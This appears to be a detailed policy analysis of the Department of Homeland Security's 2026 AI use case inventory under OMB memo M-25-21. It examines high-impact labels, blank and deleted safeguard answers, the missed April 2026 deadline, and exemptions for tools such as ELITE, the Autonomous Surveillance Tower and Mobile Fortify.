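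On this point, OMB now asks for less than it did when Just Security complained about ARGOS. Under the Biden rules, DHS had to explain how it managed the risks of each labeled tool, even if it did so poorly. None of OMB's nine current risk fields is specifically for that explanation. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the process "shouldn't be a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". He is right about the purpose of the safeguards, but OMB designed most of the boxes.

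The exception is the free-text field on potential impacts, where the rules do require some of the information the public needs to judge a tool. A reviewer can't confirm that DHS has provided that information just by checking that the field is filled in. If ICE writes that it is still identifying a tool's impacts, for example, the field is no longer empty, but the public still doesn't know what the impacts are. GAO's 2023 recommendation covered this problem too, because it told DHS both to supply the data and to make sure the data matched OMB's instructions.

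## What did DHS leave blank, fill in and remove during 2026?

A blank field breaks the rules only if DHS had to fill it in, and that depends on how the department labeled the tool. In the January 2026 inventory, DHS gave each entry one of three impact labels. Tech Policy Press counted the labels across the whole list, while FedScoop counted only active uses. The 33 entries that only Tech Policy Press counted are probably retired tools.

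| Label in January 2026 | All entries | Active uses |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact | 49 | 46 |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 |
| Total | 238 | 205 |

DHS placed 154 of its 205 active AI uses (75 percent) outside the high-impact category, and OMB did not require it to answer questions about safeguards for those uses.

The high-impact label covers 23 percent of the DHS list, compared with 12 percent of uses across the government, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The department's law enforcement work probably explains much of the gap. Nextgov found that 35 of the 86 law enforcement entries were high-impact, compared with 20 of the other 152.

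DHS also rebutted the presumption that a tool is high-impact unusually often. It made 49 of the 110 such determinations that agencies reported, although it has less than 7 percent of the government's entries. This may be partly because DHS completed this part of the form when others did not. The General Services Administration, for example, did not sort its uses by risk at all, so its inventory can't include any determinations.

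### Were more than 80 percent of the risk fields empty?

Four days after DHS published the January inventory, Tech Policy Press wrote that the risk management fields "appear to be more than 80% empty across all records". That figure may well be accurate, but it includes every tool for which DHS was allowed to leave the fields blank, so it isn't evidence that DHS broke the rules.

If DHS had answered every required question and no others, the 183 entries without a high-impact label, 77 percent of the list, would be blank. Four high-impact entries were no longer active, which brings the blank share to 79 percent. DHS also listed a high-impact Coast Guard tool as a pilot and an ICE translation tool as still in pre-deployment, and neither status requires answers. Two more entries like those would push the blank share above 80 percent, even with no required answers missing.

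The estimate is also rough. It covers a "justification" field, which is not one of OMB's nine risk fields, and "more than 80%" could mean 81 or 95 percent. If the figure were 90 percent, DHS would have left the equivalent of about 25 more entries blank, and there may not have been enough pilots and unfinished tools to account for them. Neither published count separates deployed high-impact uses from the rest, so the number of required answers missing in January is unknown.

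Government-wide figures have the same problem. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website built from OMB's combined data, reports that agencies left about 71 percent of the safeguard questions unanswered for their 445 high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those uses, nearly half. In April it filled in its risk fields for 90 deployed uses, so most of its high-impact tools apparently required no answers. AI Analytics sensibly records a blank as "not stated" rather than "no", but it does not break down the blanks by agency.

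The DHS entries that reporters described in January suggest unfinished safeguards were a bigger problem than blank fields. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that ICE's license plate tool was still going through an impact assessment and an independent evaluation. ICE was still setting up training for the tool's operators and had no fail-safe yet. It gave similar answers for Mobile Fortify and its résumé-screening tool. OMB's form allows these "in progress" answers, and in January the deadline for the safeguards was still two months away. Some required fields may have been blank too, since Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) later referred to tools that "previously did not have information" about their safeguards, though he may have meant the "in progress" answers.

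ICE completed at least one entry in full. A copy of DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* on a third-party website shows that ICE answered all nine questions about the Hurricane Score, its model for predicting which noncitizens under supervision would abscond. ICE reported that it had tested the model, assessed its impact, trained its operators and set up monitoring, and that the chief AI officer had reviewed it. ICE also acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to supervision that was too strict or too lenient.

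The answer about appeals is less satisfactory. ICE chose the option that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled them out. Someone who received a high score could not tell from this answer whether the law prohibits appeals or ICE merely finds them impractical.

### How DHS revised the list

DHS dated the revised file 12 June 2026 but did not post it until mid-July. The file includes a tool that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched on 11 June, so DHS was updating the data until about the day before the file's date.

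FedScoop compared the two versions and found that DHS had generally filled in the answers about safeguards for its high-impact tools. It also described ten other changes to entries.

| Use | January 2026 inventory | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact | Determined not high-impact |
| Consular Consolidated Database (US Citizenship and Immigration Services) | High-impact | Determined not high-impact |
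| Answer Engine (TSA) | Not labeled high-impact | High-impact |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed | Pilot |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment | Deployed |
| AskTSA (TSA) | Deployed | Deleted |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Deployed | Retired |
| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool (ICE) | Deployed | Retired |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | Pilot | Retired |
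| Source code development tool (CBP) | Pre-deployment | Retired |

OMB's guidance does not require agencies to mark their changes, so a reader has to compare the two spreadsheets to find them.

The guidance requires agencies to post their inventories as CSV files, a plain format that almost any program can open. The June update that Froude links to is an Excel workbook, and it is unclear whether DHS also posted a CSV version. If it did not, it missed an explicit requirement, although the harm would be small because anyone with spreadsheet software can convert the file.

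OMB had apparently not added DHS's revisions to its combined list by 20 August 2026, so people who rely on that list may miss them entirely. AI Analytics rebuilt its site from the list that day and still showed DHS's January figures of 238 entries, 55 of them high-impact.

### Changes to the impact labels

The hardest change to defend is the downgrade of CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, which travelers use to verify their identity. CBP gave no reason for the downgrade and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had supplied in January. It was allowed to delete them, because DHS has to provide those answers only for high-impact tools. But DHS has not met its duty under section 4(a)(iv) of M-25-21 to justify the downgrade, unless it has a legal reason to withhold its explanation or has published it elsewhere.

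Tom Bowman, a policy lawyer at CDT, told FedScoop that this "may be the most troubling entry in the set", because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". If CBP really had finished the safeguards, the downgrade saved it only the work of keeping them up to date. Tech Policy Press republished the January version of the inventory in a searchable tracker, so CBP's answers are still available, but the current DHS file does not show that CBP ever gave them.

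Officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services use the Consular Consolidated Database when they screen visa applications, and its facial recognition helps them detect fraud. DHS handled this entry better, explaining that the tool works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation gives the public reasoning it can dispute, which is the purpose of section 4(a)(iv). Bowman called a written justification "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet".

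He also complained that when DHS decides a tool is less risky than it first thought, "the file gets thinner". OMB is partly to blame, because its rules let an agency drop the answers just when outsiders have the most reason to ask how it made that decision.

TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, was the only use that DHS moved up to high-impact. DHS did not explain the change, but the duty to publish a justification applies only to decisions that exempt a tool from the safeguards. Bowman welcomed the upgrade as a place where the inventory "got more honest".

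FedScoop noted that Answer Engine went live months after the April deadline. That alone is not a violation, because agencies can start using new AI after April if the safeguards are in place. DHS reported on the tool's safeguards but marked appeals "not applicable". M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", which gives TSA some discretion. But Bowman warned that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from traveling. If he is right, it is hard to see why an appeal would be inappropriate.

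### Changes to the stage of use

When ICE moved its license plate tool back to the pilot stage, it deleted all its answers about safeguards. Bowman acknowledged that the old answers had all been "in-progress", so the deletion removed little detail, but it kept readers from learning whether ICE had finished the work.

M-25-21 requires agencies to apply the safeguards where practicable even in a genuine pilot, so ICE should have had some progress to report, although OMB did not require it to report any. People must also be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible". Opting out probably isn't possible for drivers whose plates the tool scans, so this condition gives them little protection.

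The January filing may also have given the wrong status for ICE's translation tool, which would be a more serious problem. DHS listed the tool as in pre-deployment in January, with no start date, but in June listed it as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. Since Answer Engine was the only tool DHS upgraded to high-impact, the translation tool must already have had that label in January. If ICE had fully deployed the tool by then, it was required to publish all nine answers about safeguards.

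The form does not require answers for a tool in pre-deployment, so a reviewer who accepted DHS's labels could not have spotted that omission by looking for blank fields. GAO may have accepted those labels in the February review that EconoTimes reported.

A more innocent explanation is that ICE may have run the tool as a pilot from June 2025 and entered that date, because OMB's form has a single field for the date when a use "became operational or the pilot's start date". In that case, the nine answers would not yet have been due in January, but the January entry would still have been wrong, because OMB defines pre-deployment as the development or acquisition stage. Bowman praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE was taking to reduce them. He also said that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden a tool it was using in immigration interviews for a full year.

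The same date field may also explain an apparent discrepancy in the entry for the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water. FedScoop pointed out that DHS called it a pilot in January although it had been operational since September 2024. That date may be when the pilot began. If so, the pilot had lasted 16 months when DHS published the January inventory, which is a long time for a program meant to be of "limited scale and duration".

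### Retired and deleted tools

Under OMB's guidance, an agency that stops using a tool must list it as retired in its next annual inventory, and can drop it after that. In the June update, DHS listed four tools as retired before the next annual inventory required it, but it deleted the entry for AskTSA without explaining why. TSA had used AskTSA since December 2024 to sort questions from the public and summarize customers' concerns for its staff.

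TSA may have had a legitimate reason for removing AskTSA from the inventory. It might have decided that the tool belonged with the common commercial uses that agencies can report as a group, such as sorting incoming email, or found a legal reason to withhold the entry. But if TSA has stopped using the tool, DHS will have to list it as retired in the 2026 inventory. Losing track of a customer service assistant has minor consequences, but they would be much greater if ICE removed an enforcement tool in the same way.

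The April deadline alone doesn't seem to explain the Hurricane Score's retirement, because ICE had already reported that most of the safeguards were in place and that the rest were inapplicable or ruled out. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended", and added that similar models had caused major controversies in other countries. The deadline more plausibly explains the retirement of the résumé-screening tool, which ICE started using in January before its testing was finished.

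Some of the turnover is probably ordinary experimentation. Wade Billings, a founder of the technology think tank Theia Institute, compared the inventory to throwing spaghetti at a wall to see what sticks, and said that both public and private organizations were working out which uses of AI were appropriate. CBP retired its source code tool without ever reporting a start date, which is consistent with experimentation.

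The inconsistencies also look more like poor coordination than deliberate concealment. A department trying to hide its riskiest tools would have little reason to upgrade Answer Engine or disclose that ICE had been using the translation tool since June 2025. Wirtschafter thought the inventory reflected differences among the people filling it out, and Bowman suspected that several people were checking the entries by different standards.

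CDT's Bowman said DHS deserved credit for revisiting the list "rather than just letting it gather dust for a year", although he found the revisions "puzzling and uneven". His colleague Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt, because a lot can change between annual inventories. But the update was not entirely voluntary, since OMB had told agencies to revise their inventories to reflect the April deadline.

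### The missed April deadline

After the 3 April deadline for the safeguards passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. DHS did not respond and had not posted an updated inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The same was true of the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services.

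Agencies that posted updates had often changed how they classified their tools, as DHS later would. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact tools back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. An agency could also update promptly without complying. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but reported in its inventory that it had not finished the monitoring protocols or the independent review.

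So DHS was not unusual in relabeling tools around the deadline. But removing safeguards from a tool that checks travelers' identities could do more harm than removing them from an office assistant.

The department had been through a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, and by the time of FedScoop's April article, a partial shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. "I don't think the shutdown is an excuse for not meeting legal obligations", Darrell West, a senior fellow at Brookings, told FedScoop, pointing out that agencies had known the deadline was coming. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued its rules.

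OMB moved the deadline for publishing inventories from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 because of the first shutdown, FedScoop reported, but OMB's guidance kept 3 April as the deadline for the safeguards. A shutdown could explain why DHS was late with an impact assessment or a new spreadsheet. It is a weaker excuse for continuing to use a tool without the safeguards, since DHS could have switched the tool off until the staff who had to assess it were back at work.

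It is not known whether DHS did that. Suppose ICE reported in January that it was still testing a tool, and in June that testing was complete. ICE may have finished by 3 April, complying with the safeguards but being slow to publish the results. It may have switched the tool off in April and restarted it after the tests, which the rules also allow. Or it may have kept using the tool while it finished testing in May, which would have been a violation unless it had a waiver or a valid pilot exemption. The June entry would look the same in all three cases, because OMB's form has no field for the date of the tests or any interruption in use. This is why Anex-Ries said there should be "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July.

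FedScoop's April survey found that the Department of Energy's chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document search tool. It mentioned no waivers at DHS. If DHS had granted any before the deadline, public summaries of them were already due.

DHS should have the records to answer these questions, because M-25-21 required it to document the safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB. The dates on those documents, together with records of when officers used each tool, would show whether DHS kept any tool running without the required safeguards. DHS has not publicly offered that evidence in response to FedScoop, and it did not answer the outlet's requests for comment in January, April and July before publication.

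## How does DHS decide that an enforcement tool is not high-impact?

The April 2026 deadline applied only to tools that DHS labels high-impact. Once an official determines that a tool is not high-impact, the seven safeguards no longer apply, and the only risk information DHS must still give the public is a summary of the determination and the reason for it.

For most of the 46 active tools it exempted in January, DHS wrote that the AI plays only a supporting role and is not "a principal basis" for decisions. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the phrase sets "a pretty high definitional bar".

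DHS has given this reason for two of its best-known enforcement tools, ELITE and the Autonomous Surveillance Tower. ICE officers use ELITE, an app built by Palantir, to find people they may want to deport. CBP uses the tower, made by the defense technology company Anduril, to spot people near the border.

### ELITE

ICE has used ELITE since 7 June 2025, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS's January 2026 inventory entry for the tool. The entry describes officers losing time copying addresses from hard-to-read text in rap sheets and warrants. ELITE uses commercial large language models to extract the addresses and put them in a standard format. DHS writes that the models do nothing else and were not trained on ICE data.

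DHS argues that ELITE is not high-impact because its outputs are only "normalized address data", officers check them before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. But elsewhere in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". Officers decide which leads are worth acting on and share them between offices "to coordinate enforcement operations". These leads go beyond address data because they suggest whom to look for as well as where.

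Reporting on ELITE describes a tool closer to the second version. In January 2026, 404 Media's *ELITE* used internal ICE material and an ICE official's sworn testimony to describe a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The addresses come from sources including the Department of Health and Human Services.

*Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes 404 Media's reporting on the official's testimony in an Oregon case. The official compared the map to Google Maps and said that officers go to "a more dense population", not to a house with a single pin and about a 10 percent chance that the person lives there. Skinner adds that Palantir warns against using the software to prioritize places where many potential detainees might live. If so, ICE has used ELITE in a way its maker advises against.

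*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), a legal analysis, also reports that ICE uses the tool to find "target rich" areas as well as individuals. The ACLU concluded from 404 Media's findings that the inventory seems to considerably understate the tool's scope and power.

M-25-21 covers only the parts of a system that use or rely on AI, which gives DHS a possible answer. The map and the dossiers may be ordinary software, and so may the confidence score if it comes from fixed rules that people wrote, such as adding points for a recent record. Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, made a similar argument in 2024 about an ICE tool that recommends whether to detain people. He left the tool out of the inventory because it only applied rules written by people.

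However, the memo covers the score if a statistical model produces it, even a simple one. The official's testimony suggests that the score helps officers decide which homes to visit. Even a rule-based map relies on AI for any address that a language model extracted.

DHS's entry does not mention the score, the map or the dossiers, so the public can't tell which of these descriptions is right. The difference matters because a correctly extracted address can still be out of date. If a language model copies an address perfectly from a 2019 warrant but another family has since moved in, an officer who compares the output with the warrant will find no mistake. ELITE's confidence score is supposed to identify outdated addresses, but DHS has not published how it works or how often it is wrong.

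### New hires and the missing privacy assessment

In September 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reported that ICE had given ELITE to new deportation officers before they passed their background checks. One officer who joined during ICE's hiring surge told Loftus that ELITE was among the first apps new officers receive. Five ICE officials in different regions said the app comes standard on deportation officers' phones, and that officers without completed checks were still working in their areas.

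No known official document confirms this, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus's requests for comment. So the account of who had access depends on his sources, though it is more credible because sources in different regions agreed.

Loftus also reported that DHS never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, and DHS's own entry partly supports this. The entry confirms that ELITE handles personal information, and the republished copy has no link to an assessment, even though OMB's form has a field for one. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct and publish these assessments for new technology that handles personal information, as Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026) explains. The article also cites Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, who told The Intercept that the department's privacy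 office had published one assessment in the past year. The office published 228 during her three and a half years there.

In 2019, DHS published an assessment for the Enforcement Integrated Database, an ICE system that supplies some of ELITE's data. DHS might argue that this assessment already covers ELITE, but it would cover only part of ELITE at best, because ELITE reportedly also takes addresses from outside ICE.

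The privacy law applies whether or not DHS considers a tool high-impact, so the determination does not excuse a missing assessment. But a high-impact label would also have required ICE to train officers specifically on ELITE, and to document the quality of ELITE's data and the tool's possible effects on privacy.

Medicaid officials improperly shared information about millions of people with immigration officials in January 2026, and ICE passed it on to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged. The transfer doesn't show that ELITE used the data, but ICE would have had to record what data ELITE uses in an impact assessment.

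### The Autonomous Surveillance Tower

The tower's radar scans for movement and points a camera at whatever moved. Software then checks the image for people, vehicles and animals, and alerts Border Patrol agents. Construction Dive, summarizing CBP's 2020 description, reports that agents make the final decision about what the object is and whether it poses a threat.

In the June 2026 update, which Froude quotes, DHS justified the tower's exemption by writing that the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it has learned to recognize. Hysen had given a fuller justification in December 2024, writing that the AI determines whether an object is a human or something with a similar shape, and that agents review every image alert before deciding what to do. He also wrote that he would change his mind if the model predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts sent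 agents out automatically, without human review.

According to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026), civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyze later. That is a reasonable privacy concern, but it doesn't show that DHS mislabeled the towers. If CBP later ran the images through facial recognition, that would be a separate use of AI with its own label.

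Froude disputes the label itself. She argues that agents can't watch the whole border, so they depend on what the tower flags, whereas binoculars show whatever an agent points them at. In her view, the tower's alerts determine where CBP sends armed agents, so the alerts are a principal basis for that decision.

CBP's plans support her point about dependence. In 2022 the agency wrote that it expected autonomous systems to "reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems", according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). DHS planned to add AI to 148 existing camera towers in 2026 and build 50 new ones. Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* reports that a single agent may now sit in front of nearly a dozen monitors. CBP said the technology "automates surveillance" so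 agents can concentrate on other work. EFF has counted at least 585 autonomous towers along the border with Mexico.

The towers' effect on people is less clear. Government Technology reports that internal Border Patrol memos showed more than 30 percent of camera towers were out of order in 2024. A DHS-funded study of an older tower program found strong evidence that the program reduced apprehensions, possibly because people walk around the towers. Washington Technology cites a 2025 study in which crossers who avoided surveillance zones lost twice as much water. This serious safety risk comes from people's reaction to the towers rather than from a decision based on the AI's output, so it falls outside the definition of high-impact AI.

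The determination could become harder to defend as tower software does more than detect people. An executive at General Dynamics, which also supplies towers to CBP, told the San Diego Union-Tribune that the company's AI can recognize a person carrying a long rifle or a large backpack "that might be carrying narcotics". This is close to the smuggling prediction that Hysen said would change his assessment, and M-25-21 presumes that detecting weapons in law enforcement is high-impact. DHS can't rely on its reasoning about Anduril's simpler detector to exempt General Dynamics' software.

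The setting may change too. CBP has asked to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland that overlooks most of San Clemente, California, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). CBP says the tower is for watching the sea. The Intercept (2025) reported that border towns such as Nogales and Calexico already have surveillance towers in their neighborhoods. An alert about a person means much less in a city than in empty desert at night, because nearly everyone the tower detects in a city will be a resident. M-25-21 recognizes that a new context can make an earlier evaluation misleading, so CBP would have good reason to reconsider the label if it pointed the AI at the city.

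### What counts as "a principal basis"?

DHS's best argument comes from footnote 27 of M-25-21, where Vought explains that AI can be part of a decision in a high-impact category without being high-impact itself, because its output may not "serve as a principal basis" for the decision. He also tells agencies to look at the AI's "specific output", which supports DHS's focus on what the model produces rather than on everything ICE or CBP does afterward. The list of categories presumed to be high-impact contains the same condition. So critics can't establish that a tool is high-impact just by showing that it is used for law enforcement or that its output eventually contributes to an arrest.

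But the test is whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision, and a decision can have more than one. DHS has sometimes defended itself against a much easier test. In 2024 a spokesperson said that the department does not use AI outputs as "the sole basis for any law enforcement action", according to Fortune (2024). Even if that is true of every tool DHS owns, some of them could still be high-impact.

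Human review does not settle whether a tool is high-impact, since Vought writes that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". He also writes in Section 7 of the memo that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, which is awkwardly close to DHS's claim that the tower "merely alerts". But Section 7 describes risks and does not define high-impact AI, so it is weaker evidence than the sentence about oversight.

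Much of the disagreement is about which decision to look at. An ICE officer needs legal grounds to arrest someone, and an address does not supply them. If the relevant decision is the arrest, DHS can plausibly say that ELITE plays a minor part. But officers first have to decide which home to visit, and most of the information they have may be an address and an estimate of whether it is current. The definition covers "decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights, safety or privacy. A visit from armed officers can have such an effect on everyone in the house, even if they arrest nobody.

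The same distinction applies to the tower. Its alert doesn't justify an arrest, but it may be why agents go to a particular place. With the tower, however, an agent can look at the image and see whether it shows a person or a cow. If agents review every alert, they have direct evidence before they set out, and DHS's determination is defensible. But the review can't catch people the software failed to flag.

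DHS's reasoning about ELITE is weaker. Officers can check an extracted address against the original document, but that doesn't confirm who lives there now. To justify the determination, DHS would have to explain what the confidence score does and what other evidence officers must have before they visit a home. Engelberg-Nolan and her colleagues are more cautious, answering "maybe" on whether ICE's use of ELITE violates federal AI rules or DHS's own classification. They note that the public record lacks information about the tool's accuracy, its human-review safeguards and how ICE trains agents to use it.

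DHS has also labeled tools high-impact even when people review their output. One is a CBP tool that searches social media for possible threats and grounds for refusing entry. According to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an officer or analyst manually reviews and verifies the results, which are not "the sole basis for action". DHS cites much the same protections for ELITE. In 2024 Hysen decided that the Hurricane Score, ICE's model for predicting who would abscond, affected people's rights because it was "one (of many) factors" in officers' decisions. By that standard, an address that leads officers to someone's home should probably count as affecting people's rights too.

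DHS doesn't consistently base the high-impact label on whether a tool is used to judge people or only to report facts. That distinction would be sensible, and DHS could cite it to defend its treatment of ELITE and the tower, since a flight-risk score is an opinion about what someone will do and an address isn't. But ICE labels Mobile Fortify, its face-scanning app, high-impact, even though a possible match is also a claim about a fact.

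### Does human review make the decision independent?

ICE officials present human review as a safeguard. Matthew Elliston, an ICE assistant director, said at a November 2025 conference that law enforcement has a responsibility to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions, according to Potomac Officers Club's *How ICE Uses AI*. Froude thinks DHS overestimates how much human review helps. She argues that once reviewers have seen the AI's output, it influences them even when they believe they are using their own judgment. In early 2025, Just Security likewise called people's tendency to defer to automated outputs "well-documented".

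Researchers call this tendency automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy also fell, from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

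In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction from one or the other and compared how closely they followed it. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group consisted of civil servants.

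These results don't contradict each other, because people may follow bad advice just as readily when it comes from a colleague. The high-impact label depends on whether an officer would have gone to the same house without ELITE's output, and much less on whether the officer would trust a human analyst as much as ELITE.

Neither study tested immigration officers or the tasks they do, so the results can't establish how ICE officers behave. Telling a person from a cow is usually easier than grading a mammogram, so agents reviewing the tower's alerts should catch more mistakes than the radiologists did. ELITE's confidence score may be harder to question, since an officer at a desk has no picture of who lives at an address. New hires may also be more likely to defer to the score if inexperience affects them as it did the radiologists, though this is a guess.

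DHS could measure how well officers check ELITE's leads by recording how often they reject them and how often the person turns out to live somewhere else. CBP could test whether agents notice false alerts from the tower. M-25-21 requires roughly this kind of testing and monitoring, but only for tools already labeled high-impact. So DHS can exempt a tool on the grounds that officers check its output, and is then not required to measure how well they check it.

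### The 2024 downgrades

DHS was reading the phrase narrowly before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, under the Biden administration's rules, Hysen announced that 27 uses in the presumed categories did not meet the definition. Another 39 kept the label, so he exempted 41 percent. In January 2026, DHS exempted 46 active uses and labeled 51 high-impact, an exemption rate of 47 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rules define the categories somewhat differently, but it suggests that the Trump administration continued an existing practice and extended it modestly.

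Some of the 2024 decisions were easy to defend. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, for example, uses AI to check whether an applicant's photo is good enough to print on a work permit card. If the software finds a problem, it alerts the applicant, who can upload a better photo or ignore the warning. The result has no effect on whether the agency approves the application.

Other tools look more like ELITE. ICE had tools that translated and extracted information from emails and mobile phones, and DHS exempted them because a person reviewed the output. Just Security objected that the information could still end up in an investigation or prosecution. As with ELITE, whether these tools are high-impact depends on how much the investigator relies on the extracted information and how often anyone checks the original messages.

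Hysen described a more thorough process than the current rules require. The senior AI official in each component reviewed its tools with lawyers and subject experts. The department's technology, privacy and civil rights offices then checked the results, and Hysen made the final decision. In April 2025, New America warned that cuts to DHS's oversight offices, including the civil rights office, threatened this kind of internal scrutiny.

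He also showed that DHS can exempt a tool and still protect people from its mistakes. Although the surveillance towers were exempt, he ordered CBP to apply all the safeguards to them by 1 February 2025 because of public interest in them. That deadline fell 12 days after the change of administration. The towers are still exempt, so the current rules do not require CBP to report whether it met the deadline.

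## What does the inventory tell the public about Mobile Fortify?

DHS labels its face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact, so ICE has to answer the questions about safeguards that DHS can skip for ELITE and the surveillance towers. Leaked emails, testimony and an internal privacy review have revealed a lot about the app that ICE's answers leave out.

### How a scan works

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed Mobile Fortify in June 2025, based on leaked ICE emails. An officer points a phone's camera at someone, and the app runs the photo through a CBP system normally used for people entering or leaving the country. In one email, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

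The clearest account of how officers use Mobile Fortify comes from a privacy threshold analysis, a short internal review that DHS uses to decide whether a program needs a full privacy assessment. DHS completed the analysis in February 2025, three months before ICE started using the app, and 404 Media later obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request. The officer photographs the person's face, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can use the phone's camera to capture the person's fingerprints, which the app checks against IDENT, the largest biometric database in the US government.

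ICE's January entry, *Mobile Fortify*, adds that officers can photograph an identity document and that software extracts the text for further checks. CBP's systems do all the matching, and the app "simply displays the results to ICE users".

ICE's entry does not give the order of these steps, although the order affects how officers catch mistakes. Officers take fingerprints when the face search finds nobody. If the search instead returns the wrong person, the officer has no obvious reason to take the fingerprints that could expose the error.

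The entry is also vague about what appears on the officer's screen, which ICE describes as possible matches with "associated biographic information". *Mobile Fortify*, a February 2026 fact sheet from the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, lists much more, including immigration judges' decisions, deportation orders and some information about family members. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* that the technology had "moved well beyond just confirming someone's identity".

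### Does the app verify people or identify them?

ICE writes that the app helps with "confirming individuals' identities in the field". That sounds like verification, the one-to-one check of a traveler against her own passport photo. But an officer who does not know who someone is needs identification, the one-to-many search of a whole database. CBP's Traveler Verification Service can do both, according to Biometric Update's *CBP testing facial recognition for in-car travelers at Mariposa port of entry*.

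Identification is harder because every additional photo adds another chance of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons (an invented rate). It would almost never match a traveler to the photo in someone else's passport. But a search of 200 million photos, the number in 404 Media's headline, would return 200 wrong candidates on average. CBP can remove most of them by setting a stricter standard for a match, but the software will then miss more people whose photos are in the database.

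Some people's photos won't be among those Mobile Fortify searches. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video, apparently from Chicago, in which a Border Patrol agent asks a boy on a bike for ID and the boy says he was born in the United States. Biometric Update reported that the app searches photos from passports, visas, criminal justice records and other sources. A citizen with no passport and no criminal record may not be in any of them. If he isn't, the correct result is no match, and the agent can't tell from that whether he is a citizen.

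In February 2026, WIRED reported that the app can't verify who people are, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. ICE's inventory entry is consistent with this, since it refers only to "possible matches". But 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status, and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

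ICE may have meant that the government's records of a person's status are definitive once the officer has identified the person correctly. Even if so, a wrong match would lead the officer to someone else's record. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from privacy and civil liberties advocates, points out that CBP, which developed the app, does not itself treat a face match as definitive and checks other sources, such as federal identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. The advocates knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy lets officers treat a face match as final.

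This is probably the most important thing to know about the app, but OMB's form has no field for it. ICE can describe the app's results cautiously in the inventory and still tell its officers to rely on them.

### What changed between January and June?

ICE began using Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025, 47 days after OMB issued its AI rules in M-25-21. Eight months later, in January 2026, ICE still listed "pre-deployment testing" as in progress, although officers were already using the app on the street. As with ICE's résumé-screening tool, whether that broke the rules at the time depends on whether the safeguards were due before launch or by April 2026.

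The other safeguards, including the impact assessment and the appeals process, were also unfinished in January. ICE wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

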